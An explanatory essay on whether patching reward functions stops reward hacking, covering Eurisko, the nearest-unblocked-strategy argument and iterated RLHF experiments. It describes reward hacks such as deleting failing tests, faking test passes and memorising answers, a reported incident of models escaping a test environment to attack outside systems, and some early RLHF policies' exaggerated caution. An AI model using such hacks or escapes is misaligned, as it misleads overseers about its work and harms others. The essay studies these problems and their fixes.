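People can drink less even if alcohol remains just as rewarding to their brains. After enough hangovers, someone may learn to stop after two drinks or avoid a particular bar. Friends and religious communities may disapprove of drunkenness, and governments can tax alcohol, which generally reduces drinking by raising the price. These measures can work by adding drawbacks to drinking or keeping people away from it.

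A recent trial suggests how much people can change in this way. Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, offered all their patients up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy covering motivation, craving and avoiding relapse. At first, the patients drank heavily (at least 60 grams of alcohol for men or 48 for women) on 57% of days. After 26 weeks, this share had fallen by 26 percentage points among those who received therapy and placebo injections. The therapy can't explain the whole drop, because people often seek help when their drinking is at its worst and would have improved somewhat anyway.

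Social pressure can also encourage drinking. According to *Genes Contributing to the Development of Alcoholism*, the protection from one copy of the inactive ALDH2 variant weakened in Japan as the pressure to drink increased. The variant hadn't changed, but more of its carriers were apparently willing to put up with the flushing.

Norms and taxes can adapt much faster than genes. If people switch from beer to cheap spirits, a government can raise the tax on spirits the next year. But drinkers can respond too, for example by buying untaxed alcohol or drinking in private.

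### Medicines that change the response to alcohol

US regulators have approved only three medicines for alcohol use disorder: disulfiram, naltrexone and acamprosate. Disulfiram blocks the enzyme that removes acetaldehyde, so a patient who drinks after taking it gets a reaction much like that of someone with the inactive ALDH2 variant. Naltrexone blocks opioid receptors, which reduces some of the reward from drinking.

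Researchers are now testing semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug that mimics the hormone GLP-1. The gut releases GLP-1 after a meal, and some brain cells also produce it. Several brain regions involved in reward have GLP-1 receptors.

In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 48 adults to low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. None of the participants was trying to cut down. Before treatment and again after about eight weeks, the researchers offered them their favourite drink in a laboratory. Participants could earn money by delaying their first drink for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as they liked.

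People on semaglutide drank less in the second session. The effect size was 0.48, where 0.3 counts as medium and 0.5 as large, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.11 to 0.85. Only 25 people had complete data for this comparison, partly because some chose not to drink at all.

Outside the laboratory, the semaglutide group reported less craving and had fewer drinks on days when they drank. Neither their number of drinking days nor their average consumption over all days was significantly lower than in the placebo group. Semaglutide seems to have made it easier to stop after a few drinks, with little effect on whether people started.

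Klausen and colleagues ran a larger and longer trial. They enrolled 108 treatment-seeking people with both obesity and alcohol use disorder, and aimed for a weekly dose of 2.4 milligrams, nearly five times the dose in Hendershot's main test. To conceal who was getting the medicine, participants wore blindfolds and listened to music during the injections, since the semaglutide pen might click. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41 percentage points with semaglutide and 26 with the placebo. After adjustment for differences at the start, the fall was 13.7 points greater with semaglutide (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 22.0), or about four fewer heavy drinking days a month.

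Results on a blood test that reflects recent drinking also improved in the semaglutide group and did not change in the placebo group, so the finding doesn't rest only on participants' reports. However, 57% of the semaglutide group had nausea, compared with 7% of the placebo group, so many people probably guessed which treatment they were getting.

A third trial had more mixed results. AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) reports that Joseph Schacht and colleagues gave 50 adults semaglutide tablets or a placebo for eight weeks. The main measure was participants' craving when the researchers exposed them to alcohol cues, and semaglutide did not significantly reduce it. Semaglutide did reduce heavy drinking days and everyday craving. However, people in the placebo group were more likely to guess their treatment correctly, and the researchers did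 not use a blood test to check reported drinking.

The three trials together suggest that semaglutide moderately reduces heavy drinking, at least in overweight people. We should know more after a trial at 18 US veterans' hospitals, where researchers plan to enrol 622 patients, according to ABC11's *Could GLP-1 drugs help treat alcohol addiction?* (2026).

It is less clear whether semaglutide works by making alcohol less rewarding. Animal studies cited by Klausen and colleagues indicate that GLP-1 medicines reduce drinking only if they stimulate receptors in the brain. *Do GLP-1 Receptor Agonists Alter Brain Responses to Reward-Related Cues?* suggests that these medicines weaken the burst of dopamine that follows a reward cue, but calls this interpretation provisional. Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, give equal weight to indirect explanations such as nausea,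 feeling full sooner and weight loss. If nausea is the main cause, semaglutide works rather like disulfiram, by adding a penalty, whereas weakening the dopamine response would come closer to changing the reward itself.

It would still be a blunter change than a penalty an AI developer writes for one particular hack, because semaglutide also reduces patients' appetite for food. Patients who took it in the Klausen trial lost 11 kilograms on average. Singh and Das add that no randomised trial has shown that people continue to drink less after they stop taking a GLP-1 medicine.

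### One patient whose food preoccupation returned

A medicine's effect might also fade while the patient is still taking it. *Brain activity associated with breakthrough food preoccupation in an individual on tirzepatide* (Choi, Nho and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient with obesity and episodes of uncontrolled eating who took tirzepatide for diabetes. The drug acts on receptors for GLP-1 and a related gut hormone. Surgeons had placed electrodes in the patient's nucleus accumbens for a trial of brain stimulation.

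In two earlier participants, slow electrical activity in this region was stronger during severe preoccupation with food than at rest. The patient on tirzepatide showed no such difference in the second to fourth months after surgery, and reported only five severe episodes in that time, with none in the fourth month. The difference appeared in the fifth month, although the patient was on the maximum dose. Severe episodes then became more frequent, reaching seven in the seventh month. Choi and colleagues estimate that the change in brain activity came about seven weeks before the change in behaviour.

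The brain may have adapted to the medicine, and the old reward response may have come back. But the evidence comes from one patient with no control condition, and the comparison uses only ten recordings of severe episodes. Recovery from surgery or other changes in the patient's life may explain the pattern instead. Adaptation of this kind would also differ from finding a new loophole, because the patient went back to the original problem.

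### Slow repair and repeated patching

Evolution acts through differences in how many children people have, so it can't help someone who becomes dependent on alcohol at 30, and even that person's distant descendants may benefit only slightly. An AI developer, by contrast, can respond to a single bad rollout. The company Cursor can complete a training cycle for its coding model in about five hours, and roughly 11 million of those cycles would fit into 6,400 years.

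One possible advantage of the slow pace is that nobody's reward circuitry is revised repeatedly during their lifetime, apart from inherited changes that come with events such as puberty. People with two copies of the inactive ALDH2 variant have them from birth, so they never learn to enjoy heavy drinking and then look for a way around a new penalty. Each child starts learning afresh, as if a developer restarted training from the original model after every patch. A policy that continues training through many patches may instead carry over a general habit of searching for exploits that the grader doesn't yet penalize.

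This contrast is weaker for repairs that leave the circuit unchanged. Drinkers can learn to avoid taxes, hide bottles from their families or skip their disulfiram before a party, and they can teach these tricks to others. But this practice at evading restrictions doesn't prompt anyone to change the reward that alcohol produces in drinkers' brains.

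## Eurisko's fleets and the dispute over patching a reward

In 1981, a program called Eurisko helped its author win a war-game tournament with a very odd fleet. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 he won again with a different fleet. Changing the rules is a lot like patching a reward, and people who doubt that patches work have cited the case. The case is weaker evidence than it first appears, partly because the author did much of the work himself.

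### Eurisko's two victories

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote Eurisko to discover new concepts and rules of thumb in many fields. He applied it to Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. A fleet could have up to 100 ships, with about 50 design choices for each, and the rules filled more than a hundred pages. Most battles required little tactical skill, so the better-designed fleet usually won.

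In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) describes entering 146 concepts from the game by hand and supplying a sensible starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered this fleet at random and simulated battles between different versions. It then looked for differences that might explain why one version beat another, turned them into design rules such as "more armour is better", and used those rules to guide later changes. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000.

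Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons, whereas the typical opponent had about 20 ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed 15 of Eurisko's ships and only 5 of the enemy's, but Eurisko still had 81 ships to the enemy's 15. After three more exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships and the enemy had 1.

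Eurisko also exploited flaws in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 people to 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left enough crew to run the ship. The fleet also included a tiny ship that was almost impossible to hit. If the other ships were losing, they could withdraw for repairs while the tiny one held off the enemy, and then start the battle again. Lenat pointed this out to his opponent in the final, who did a few calculations and surrendered.

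These were loopholes in the organisers' model of war. But Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so from his point of view Eurisko was doing its job. On another occasion the program did hack a measure that Lenat cared about. Eurisko kept a "worth" score for each of its rules of thumb, and Lenat noticed that one new rule's score kept rising. According to Johnson, the rule did nothing useful. It found the most highly rated new concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

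For 1982, the organisers banned repairs, which made the tiny ship nearly worthless, and changed several other rules. They were also responding to problems besides Eurisko. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of proposed changes, Housman (1982) complains that some games had lasted over 400 turns without a result, and suggests limiting ammunition and giving every attack some chance of hitting a small fighter. Lenat says that the runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet, so at least one other player had found much the same weakness.

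Most of the ships in Lenat's 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armour at all, the reverse of the year before. They still had no large weapons, although the new rules had made these much cheaper. Many of Eurisko's specific design rules were now useless, but its more general ones still applied, including one that recommended choosing values near the extreme but not quite at it. Lenat won again, and he told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time. He didn't enter again.

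### How much of this was Eurisko's work?

Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. About every 12 hours of computer time, he went through the results, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He says the program produced all the innovative designs, but that neither could have won alone.

Some readers think even 40% is generous. A commenter on the forum post *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* notes that Lenat was trying to promote his program, and the post suggests that anyone who simulated enough battles could have found a winning fleet. But the game's designers had also used a computer model, and they concluded from it that the best fleet was about 20 huge ships.

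It is also hard to say how much of the second victory came from what Eurisko had learned. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers published the final 1982 rules only a week or so before the tournament, and that in the first year this would have been too little time to find a winning fleet. His account suggests that the general design rules saved a lot of work. But an archive of Stanford computer files holds a copy of Housman's draft, dated five months before the tournament and filed under Lenat's initials, so Lenat probably had a fair idea of the new rules before they were published.

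The case shows that a patch can close the loopholes it targets and leave others that are just as valuable. But it covers only one round of patching, and because Lenat withdrew, we don't know whether five more rounds would have closed the rest.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argues that this kind of failure is predictable. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, he imagines an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a large penalty for that. It switches to cocaine. They ban all the known drugs, and it considers inventing a new one. They ban it from forcing drugs on anyone, and it plans to pay humans to do so. Eventually it plans an advertising campaign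 to persuade people to take heroin.

The programmers penalise that as well, and the AI goes back to helping landladies. The penalty seems to work until the AI becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will. It then notices that it could alter people's brains directly.

Yudkowsky also states the argument in general terms. Let U_i be the AI's goal in round i, written as a function that scores outcomes, and let X_i be the best-scoring option it can find. If people dislike X_i, they add a penalty P_i, which is negative for the outcomes they want to exclude and zero for everything else:

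$$U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i$$

The penalty doesn't remove whatever made X_i score well. Options that share this feature but fall just outside the penalty keep their old scores, so one of them may well be the new best option. If the AI can't yet find such an option, its behaviour improves, but the problem returns when its abilities grow.

The argument works only if the AI is searching for whatever scores highest, there are too many options for anyone to check them all, and the designers can't define exactly what they want. We could safely ban the centre square in tic-tac-toe, because we can list the other eight squares and see that none of them is equivalent to it. The third condition rules out games like chess, where the goal can be defined exactly.

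Yudkowsky calls a problem "patch-resistant" if most simple solutions make it reappear somewhere else. Such a problem can still be solvable. He thinks the nearest unblocked strategy problem would mostly disappear if an AI's goals covered everything people care about, but that nobody yet knows how to build such an AI. People use a vast amount of knowledge to interpret even a short instruction like "Don't do anything harmful", and a handful of penalties conveys very little of it. He would prefer to give an AI a list of approved strategies and let it use only those.

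In the comments on Arbital, a researcher whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul agrees that maximising a goal while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties looks doomed, but he thinks people are therefore unlikely to build AI that way. Developers now do something fairly close to it when they add a style check or a rubric item against a hack. The main difference is that they patch the training reward, which the policy learns from but does not necessarily adopt as a goal. The policy may therefore never find a loophole that a perfect maximiser would exploit.

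### When does patching succeed?

Suppose a coding model can find three hacks, which score 10, 9.5 and 9, while honest work scores 8. The developers patch whichever hack they see, cutting its reward to 0, and then train the model until it settles on the highest-scoring strategy that remains.

| Strategy | Real value | Reward at start | After patch 1 | After patch 2 | After patch 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
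| Hack A: delete the failing tests | 0 | **10** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hack B: make every test report a pass | 0 | 9.5 | **9.5** | 0 | 0 |
| Hack C: memorise the tested answers | 1 | 9 | 9 | **9** | 0 |
| Honest work | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | **8** |

The bold figures mark the strategy the model settles on. The first two patches work as intended but raise real value only from 0 to 1. The third raises it to 8. If the developers had stopped after two patches, they might have wrongly concluded that patching was useless.

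In general, let H be the set of hacks that the policy can find and R the current reward function. Patching succeeds when

$$\max_{h \in H} R(h) < R(\text{honest work})$$

In words, no hack the policy can find still outscores honest work. Developers therefore don't need to close every loophole. A hack that scores 7 does no harm here, because honest work scores higher.

Developers can also meet the condition by raising the reward for honest work. If better training or clearer instructions raised it from 8 to 9.6, they would only have to patch hack A. If a task is impossible, honest work scores 0, and any hack that scores above 0 will beat it. A careless patch can also lower the reward for honest work. If a new style check also penalises legitimate code and reduces that reward to 6, a hack that scores 7 will beat honest work.

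Patches don't have to catch every instance of a hack either. If the developers detect hack A with probability q and give it zero reward when they do, its average reward is 10(1 − q), which falls below 8 once q exceeds 20%. But some versions of the hack may be harder to detect than others. If the policy learns to use only those, it has in effect found a new hack with a lower q.

The set H is the hardest part of the condition to control, because it can grow. Suppose a policy finds a fourth hack, worth 9.8, in one out of every million rollouts. It has about a 10% chance of finding the hack within 100,000 rollouts and is almost certain to find it within 10 million, and training can then reinforce it. A more capable policy might find it much sooner. Yudkowsky, in effect, argues that H grows faster than developers can patch the hacks in it.

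### Learning the rule behind the patches

Developers might do better if each patch covered hacks they hadn't yet seen. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and then a red one after they forbid breaking blue ones too. Armstrong suggests giving the robot the whole list of patches and having it work out what they have in common, which is presumably that it shouldn't break vases.

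He would like this to work for less obvious cases. He asks whether an AI could infer that it shouldn't imprison small children from rules against vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people. He leaves the question open, and worries that the AI might learn to manipulate people instead.

In the example above, if the patch for hack A generalised successfully, the rewards for B and C would fall as well. One commenter on Armstrong's post thinks neural networks are well suited to this, because they tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a long list of colours. Another points out that the unwanted rule is sometimes the simpler one. If people deliver the reward by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits the evidence perfectly and is simpler than any account of what those people value.

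Yudkowsky had already doubted learning from examples, arguing on Arbital that a set of bad behaviours labelled by humans is unlikely to cover all the ways a plan can go wrong. The objection is weaker for language models, because they can recognise much of what people mean by cheating before anyone shows them a hack. It still has some force when a policy finds a hack that people would disagree about.

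### Pope and Belrose: developers have more control than evolution

AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that AI is easier to control than pessimists believe, partly because AI training differs from evolution. Pope (2023) writes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the animals in each generation learn over billions of steps, then die, and what they learned is lost. Evolution then slightly changes the mix of inherited traits.

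In Pope's view, evolution could therefore only search over fairly simple reward circuits, and each animal then learned from whatever it encountered. Evolution couldn't correct a reward given for the wrong behaviour or provide new experiences to fix a problem. AI developers can do both, because they choose the training data and decide what reward each action receives.

Pope draws on this difference to explain why people use contraception even though evolution selected for reproduction. According to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he thinks evolution couldn't reward our ancestors for pursuing genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it. Modern AI models do learn about human values during training, so developers have something to reinforce.

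The slow, partial repair of the alcohol loophole fits Pope's point. Pope and Belrose show that developers have far more ways to intervene than evolution did, but not that developers will know which rewards to assign when a policy does something unexpected.

Some critics instead compare an animal's lifetime to a single training run, and evolution to the whole field of AI research, in which researchers revise their methods between models. On this view, developers are still searching for a good reward function by trial and error, although much faster than evolution did.

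Another objection is that developers may not always get to try again. A critic in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* argues that a serious mistake with a powerful AI could kill everyone before anyone could give it a thumbs-down and retrain it. Pope replies that direct access to a network's internal connections gives developers better control than evolution had, even if they don't understand how the network works. That is a reason to expect fewer mistakes, but it doesn't address the objection that developers couldn't correct a fatal one.

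### Byrnes's answer

Byrnes, whose theory of the brain separates learned behaviour from inherited reward circuits, responds to Pope and Belrose's essay in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Pope and Belrose had written that, for AI, "we are the innate reward system", and had stressed that human innate drives are fairly simple. Byrnes replies that this simplicity helps little when nobody knows what the drives are. He guesses that describing the ones related to compassion would take hundreds of lines of code.

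Byrnes also denies that RLHF recreates these drives. A reward model learns the preferences of adults, which come from both innate drives and decades of experience. It might learn what adults find funny, for example, without containing anything like the circuit that makes a baby laugh. He accepts that a reward model may capture adult preferences well, but says that developers should argue for this directly instead of appealing to the simplicity of the drives.

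Byrnes mainly objects that Pope and Belrose base their conclusions on current language models. He expects the most powerful future AI to be more like a brain, and to keep learning as it thinks and acts. Developers can test today's language models thousands of times from the same starting point. An AI that learned from each experience would be slightly different after every test, so earlier results might no longer apply.

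Belrose replies to Byrnes that the argument holds for almost any AI whose internal connections developers can adjust directly. Byrnes doesn't claim to have refuted it for language models. If future AI is trained much as language models are, he finds many of the optimistic claims plausible, but he also finds less optimistic accounts plausible and takes no side.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that a brain-like AI would have one learning process that improves its understanding of the world and another that adjusts its desires to match the reward. The longer the second process runs, the better the desires fit the reward function, including its mistakes. A patch changes which mistakes the reward function contains, and training then fits the AI's desires to those that remain.

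Byrnes doubts that it would help to stop adjusting the desires early, while they still resemble what the developers intended, because the good desire won't necessarily come first. He thinks an AI would probably learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", since people react when they catch it misleading them, in which case stopping early would preserve the wrong desire.

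A more selective approach may work better. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns what compassion should respond to mainly when other people are physically present, and keeps using what it learned when they are absent. Most people therefore don't learn to betray absent friends, even when they could get away with it. But an AI whose desires no longer change may apply them badly in unfamiliar situations. For example, an AI that has learned to value human flourishing might have no sensible way to judge a technology that changes what "human flourishing" means. Byrnes says he has no solution to this dilemma.

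### Millidge: rewards are plentiful, information about what people want is scarce

In August 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued more broadly against relying on patches. He thinks "reward hacking" is a misleading name, because the policy is doing what training selects for. If a verifier checks only the final answer, an answer the policy worked out honestly and one it copied from an answer key earn the same reward. Training reinforces both, and the reward contains no information that people object to one of them.

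Millidge compares good behaviour to a shallow valley surrounded by deeper ones. Training on human text starts the policy in or near the shallow valley, and each patch raises the walls that keep it there. A long task with many possible actions has too many ways out for developers to block them all, and policies explore more of them every year because companies keep increasing the amount of training. He expects that finding and blocking these routes by hand will eventually fail.

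One response is to automate the defence by training the reward model to catch the policy's newest hacks while the policy trains against it. Millidge favours this and expects it to work for a while. His deeper worry is that the policy can learn any amount about the reward model by trying different outputs and getting them scored, but the reward model can't learn people's wishes this way, because in difficult cases only people can say what they want.

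A pass or fail verdict carries at most one bit of information. Suppose a policy makes 10 million attempts and people check 10,000 of them. The policy can receive up to 10 million bits about how the verifier behaves, while the people supply at most 10,000 bits about what they want. Millidge admits that this comparison may be too pessimistic, since a human judgment may generalise much further than a single reward. For example, one ruling that it is wrong to tamper with tests could settle thousands of cases. Recognising a bad solution is also often easier than inventing one.

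Another response is to treat the reward function as uncertain. Suppose developers think one reward function is 90% likely to be right and an alternative is 10% likely. An action that scores 10 under the first but −100 under the second has an expected score of −1, so a safer action that scores 9 under both is much better. Ordinary training uses only the first reward function, so it favors the riskier action. Millidge likes accounting for uncertainty in principle but calls it disappointing in practice. It requires a lot of resources, and developers still lack the same information because they have to specify which reward functions are possible and how likely each one is.

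Millidge concedes that patches are probably very effective in the short term, and that their limits may be a long way off. Many current hacks have nothing to do with subtle questions about human values. He discusses an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked an outside company's systems. By his account, the task was impossible because the necessary files were missing, the verifier didn't detect this, and the models had no way to report it. Any competent judge model could have classified the attack as wrong, but nobody had connected such a judgment to the reward.

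He therefore proposes several repairs, most of which would help meet the condition that honest work should earn more reward than any hack. A model could appeal against an impossible task or a broken verifier if it supplied evidence someone could check, which would give it an honest option where it previously had none. To discourage frivolous appeals, he would have the model state the probability p that its appeal will succeed and penalize it by (p − o)², where o is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. For an appeal with a 30% chance of success, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model says 30% and 0.57 if it says 90%, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

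Other proposals would make hacking less rewarding. The verifier would keep an archive of past hacks and use it to invent new tests, so that old hacks would stop working. After each task, the model could confess to any hacks, with a separate reward for accurate confessions. A stronger verifier would settle disagreements between the confession and the first verifier, and would randomly audit some rollouts that appeared clean. Finally, Millidge would train a fresh model to imitate the first model's rollouts, with labels showing which ones contained hacks. He would then instruct the new model not to hack, and release it instead of the first.

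Millidge's goal is a system in which hacking is harder than doing the task properly. He does not claim that these measures would make hacking impossible, since the stronger verifier can be wrong too, and all the verifiers may share a blind spot. His disagreement with the optimists is therefore narrower than it first seems. Both think patches can work for now, but Millidge expects them to fail once training becomes powerful enough.

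### Predictions for the experiments

If Yudkowsky is right, the hack that appears after a patch should often resemble the one before it. Hacks should also return when developers make the policy more capable, even if it has behaved well for some time. Armstrong's proposal would look promising if a system trained on several patched hacks also avoided kinds it wasn't trained on. To test this, researchers have to keep some hacks out of training and check for them afterwards.

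If Pope and Belrose are right, real quality should keep improving as developers correct the rewards and collect new data. A gain in the fourth or fifth round would be stronger evidence for this than a gain in the first, which almost everyone expects.

Byrnes would expect hacking to increase with further training on the same flawed reward, and he would expect a patch to interrupt the increase only temporarily. His argument is about a kind of AI that nobody has built, so experiments on language models can provide only indirect evidence about it.

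Millidge's position implies that gains will be large at first, because so many verifiers have obvious faults, and then shrink as the remaining hacks become harder to judge. Automated repair should work well against hacks that any careful reader would recognise. On ambiguous cases, it should stop improving unless people keep supplying new judgments, even if developers add more rounds of training.

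## Iterated RLHF: retraining the reward model on the policy's newest outputs

Iterated RLHF tests fairly directly whether patching a reward stops reward hacking, because each round gives developers a new chance to correct the reward. In the main controlled study, four rounds greatly reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. The results also depended on how the policy was initialised each round. A policy that had learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover when trained on a better one.

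### History, 2017 to 2024

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A person, or a program standing in for one, compared pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and a reward predictor learned from these choices while the policy was training. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the policy for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, because the predictor had captured only part of the real reward. The result was extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

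Five years later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when the reward model never changes. Human judgments are expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train and check smaller proxy models. When a policy trained against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. They fitted it with

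$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the KL penalty). The peak comes where log d = α/β − 1. The score is back at its starting level where log d = α/β, which is at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β and about the same α. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.30 to 0.25 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 106 to about 403, so a modest improvement in the reward model can allow far more training before quality falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) fits a newer law to experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

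In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) retrained their models about once a week. Each time, they had crowdworkers compare answers from their best policies, added the results to their existing data, and trained new reward models and policies. To check that the benefit did not come simply from having more data, they trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from early models and another on an equally large set in which two thirds of the comparisons came from improved models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

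Meta used a similar routine for its Llama models. *Llama 2* (2023) says that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade unless it is trained on samples from the newest policy, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of new annotations.

### Why fresh comparisons help

Fresh comparisons help because training moves the policy away from the kind of answers the reward model learned from. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained reward models on answers from policies that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. In one set of runs, the policy's answers then grew from 218 to 847 tokens (words or parts of words). The reward model had probably seen few answers that long, so it was largely extrapolating from shorter ones.

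The flaw that a policy exploits depends on the particular reward model, even when the reward models learn from the same pool of comparisons. One such model gave high scores to confident detail, and policies trained against it made up facts about nonexistent books, laws and towns in at least 97% of test questions. Another rewarded the appearance of diligence, and its policies often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. Replacing a reward model can therefore introduce a new loophole even if it removes the old one.

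Fresh comparisons can correct errors of this kind. If people compare two answers of 800 tokens, one padded and one full of substance, their choice gives the new reward model information that the old data lacked. This doesn't work if both answers share the same fault or if people happen to like it.

Whether retraining helps also depends on what the annotators are asked to choose. Some of Bai and colleagues' early policies responded to almost any sensitive question with exaggerated caution, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. In the harmlessness data, crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two answers. The data therefore showed what to avoid but little about what an excellent answer to a harmful request would look like, and more comparisons of the same kind would not have helped much. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on a larger share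 of ordinary requests for help.

### The experiment by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi

Wolf and colleagues used Gao's method to study repeated retraining. Their gold model has 7 billion parameters, the policy has 410 million, and the main reward models have 70 million. The policy had first learned to imitate example answers, and this version is the original checkpoint. Each round then has seven steps:

1. The policy from the previous round writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the original checkpoint does this.
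2. The gold model marks the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers decide how to combine the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds.
4. They train a new reward model on the resulting data, starting from the same initial network every time.
5. They use this reward model alone or combine it with earlier ones.
6. They choose a starting point for the policy.
7. They train the policy for 6,000 steps, and it writes the answers for the next round.

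They ran four rounds, and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance. One configuration had only four seeds. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy on 2,000 instructions it had not trained on.

Steps 3, 5 and 6 are the choices they tested. For the data, they could keep only the newest 1,000 comparisons, keep everything, or sample a fixed total equally from all rounds. For the reward, they could use only the newest model, average the scores of all models so far, take the lowest score, or average the models' parameters into a single network. Taking the lowest score is the most cautious option, because an answer then needs a high score from every model to get a high reward. If three models score an answer 5, 5 and −2, the average is 2.7 but the lowest score is −2.

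The policy could restart from the original checkpoint, continue from the latest version, or start somewhere in between:

$$\pi_k^{\text{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\,\pi_{k-1}$$

Here π stands for the policy's parameters, k is the round, "init" marks the start of a round, and η is a number between 0 and 1. If η is 0.5, the new round starts halfway between the points where the previous one began and ended, and if η is 1, it starts where the previous one ended.

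### What four rounds achieved

The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round when all the data was kept and the policy was restarted each time. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original checkpoint kept positive gold scores even beyond that point, whichever data was used. Keeping all the comparisons worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200.

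The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration. Average scores also understated the problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of scores, the gap between the reward model and the gold model widened again at high KL divergence in every round.

Combining reward models made little difference when each had 70 million parameters. At 160 million, averaging their scores or taking the lowest one came close to the results of keeping all the data.

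These findings favour the view that patches accumulate, since an independent measure of quality improved over several rounds. But the experiment measured only the size of the gap, not the flaws behind it, so the overoptimisation left in round four could come from an old loophole or a new one. A new one is a real possibility, because in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy found mostly new ways to hack a reward model that researchers had retrained on known hacks.

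It is also unclear whether further rounds would ever settle. Wolf and colleagues borrow the idea of a "performatively stable" model, one that would not change if developers retrained it on the outputs of a policy trained against it. A known theorem guarantees that retraining converges on such a model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally doesn't meet that condition. In the earlier coding example, hack A scored 10 and hack B scored 9.5, so lowering the reward for A by 0.6 would eventually move the policy from A to B.

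### Was it newer data or just more data?

Newer data helped even when the amount stayed the same. A reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first-round model, which also had 1,000. Training on the comparisons from all rounds, which totaled 4,000 by round four, worked better still.

The amount of data probably matters a lot at this scale. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. In the rent-seeking study, Wang and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 80,000, all from the original policies, and used the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers. The share of the apparent improvement that their gold models did not confirm fell from 42% to 17%. Picking among a policy's existing answers shifts its outputs much less than reinforcement learning does,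 so older data may be more useful for picking answers than for reinforcement learning.

A cleaner test would compare four rounds with a single round that used 4,000 comparisons from the original checkpoint. Wolf and colleagues report no such run. Bai and colleagues came closest with an experiment on equally large datasets, which suggests that newer data has a benefit beyond adding more comparisons.

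### Repairing the reward without rewinding the policy

Continuing from the latest policy gave the worst results. These policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the original checkpoint, with data sampled the same way, improved every round. Policies that started partway between the two also improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

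Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. A policy can learn only from answers it writes. Suppose it writes eight answers to each prompt during training. If 10% of its answers are honest attempts, at least one of the eight will be honest 57% of the time. If only 0.1% are, that falls to 0.8%. Even if the new reward model would score an honest answer far above the hack, it will rarely receive one.

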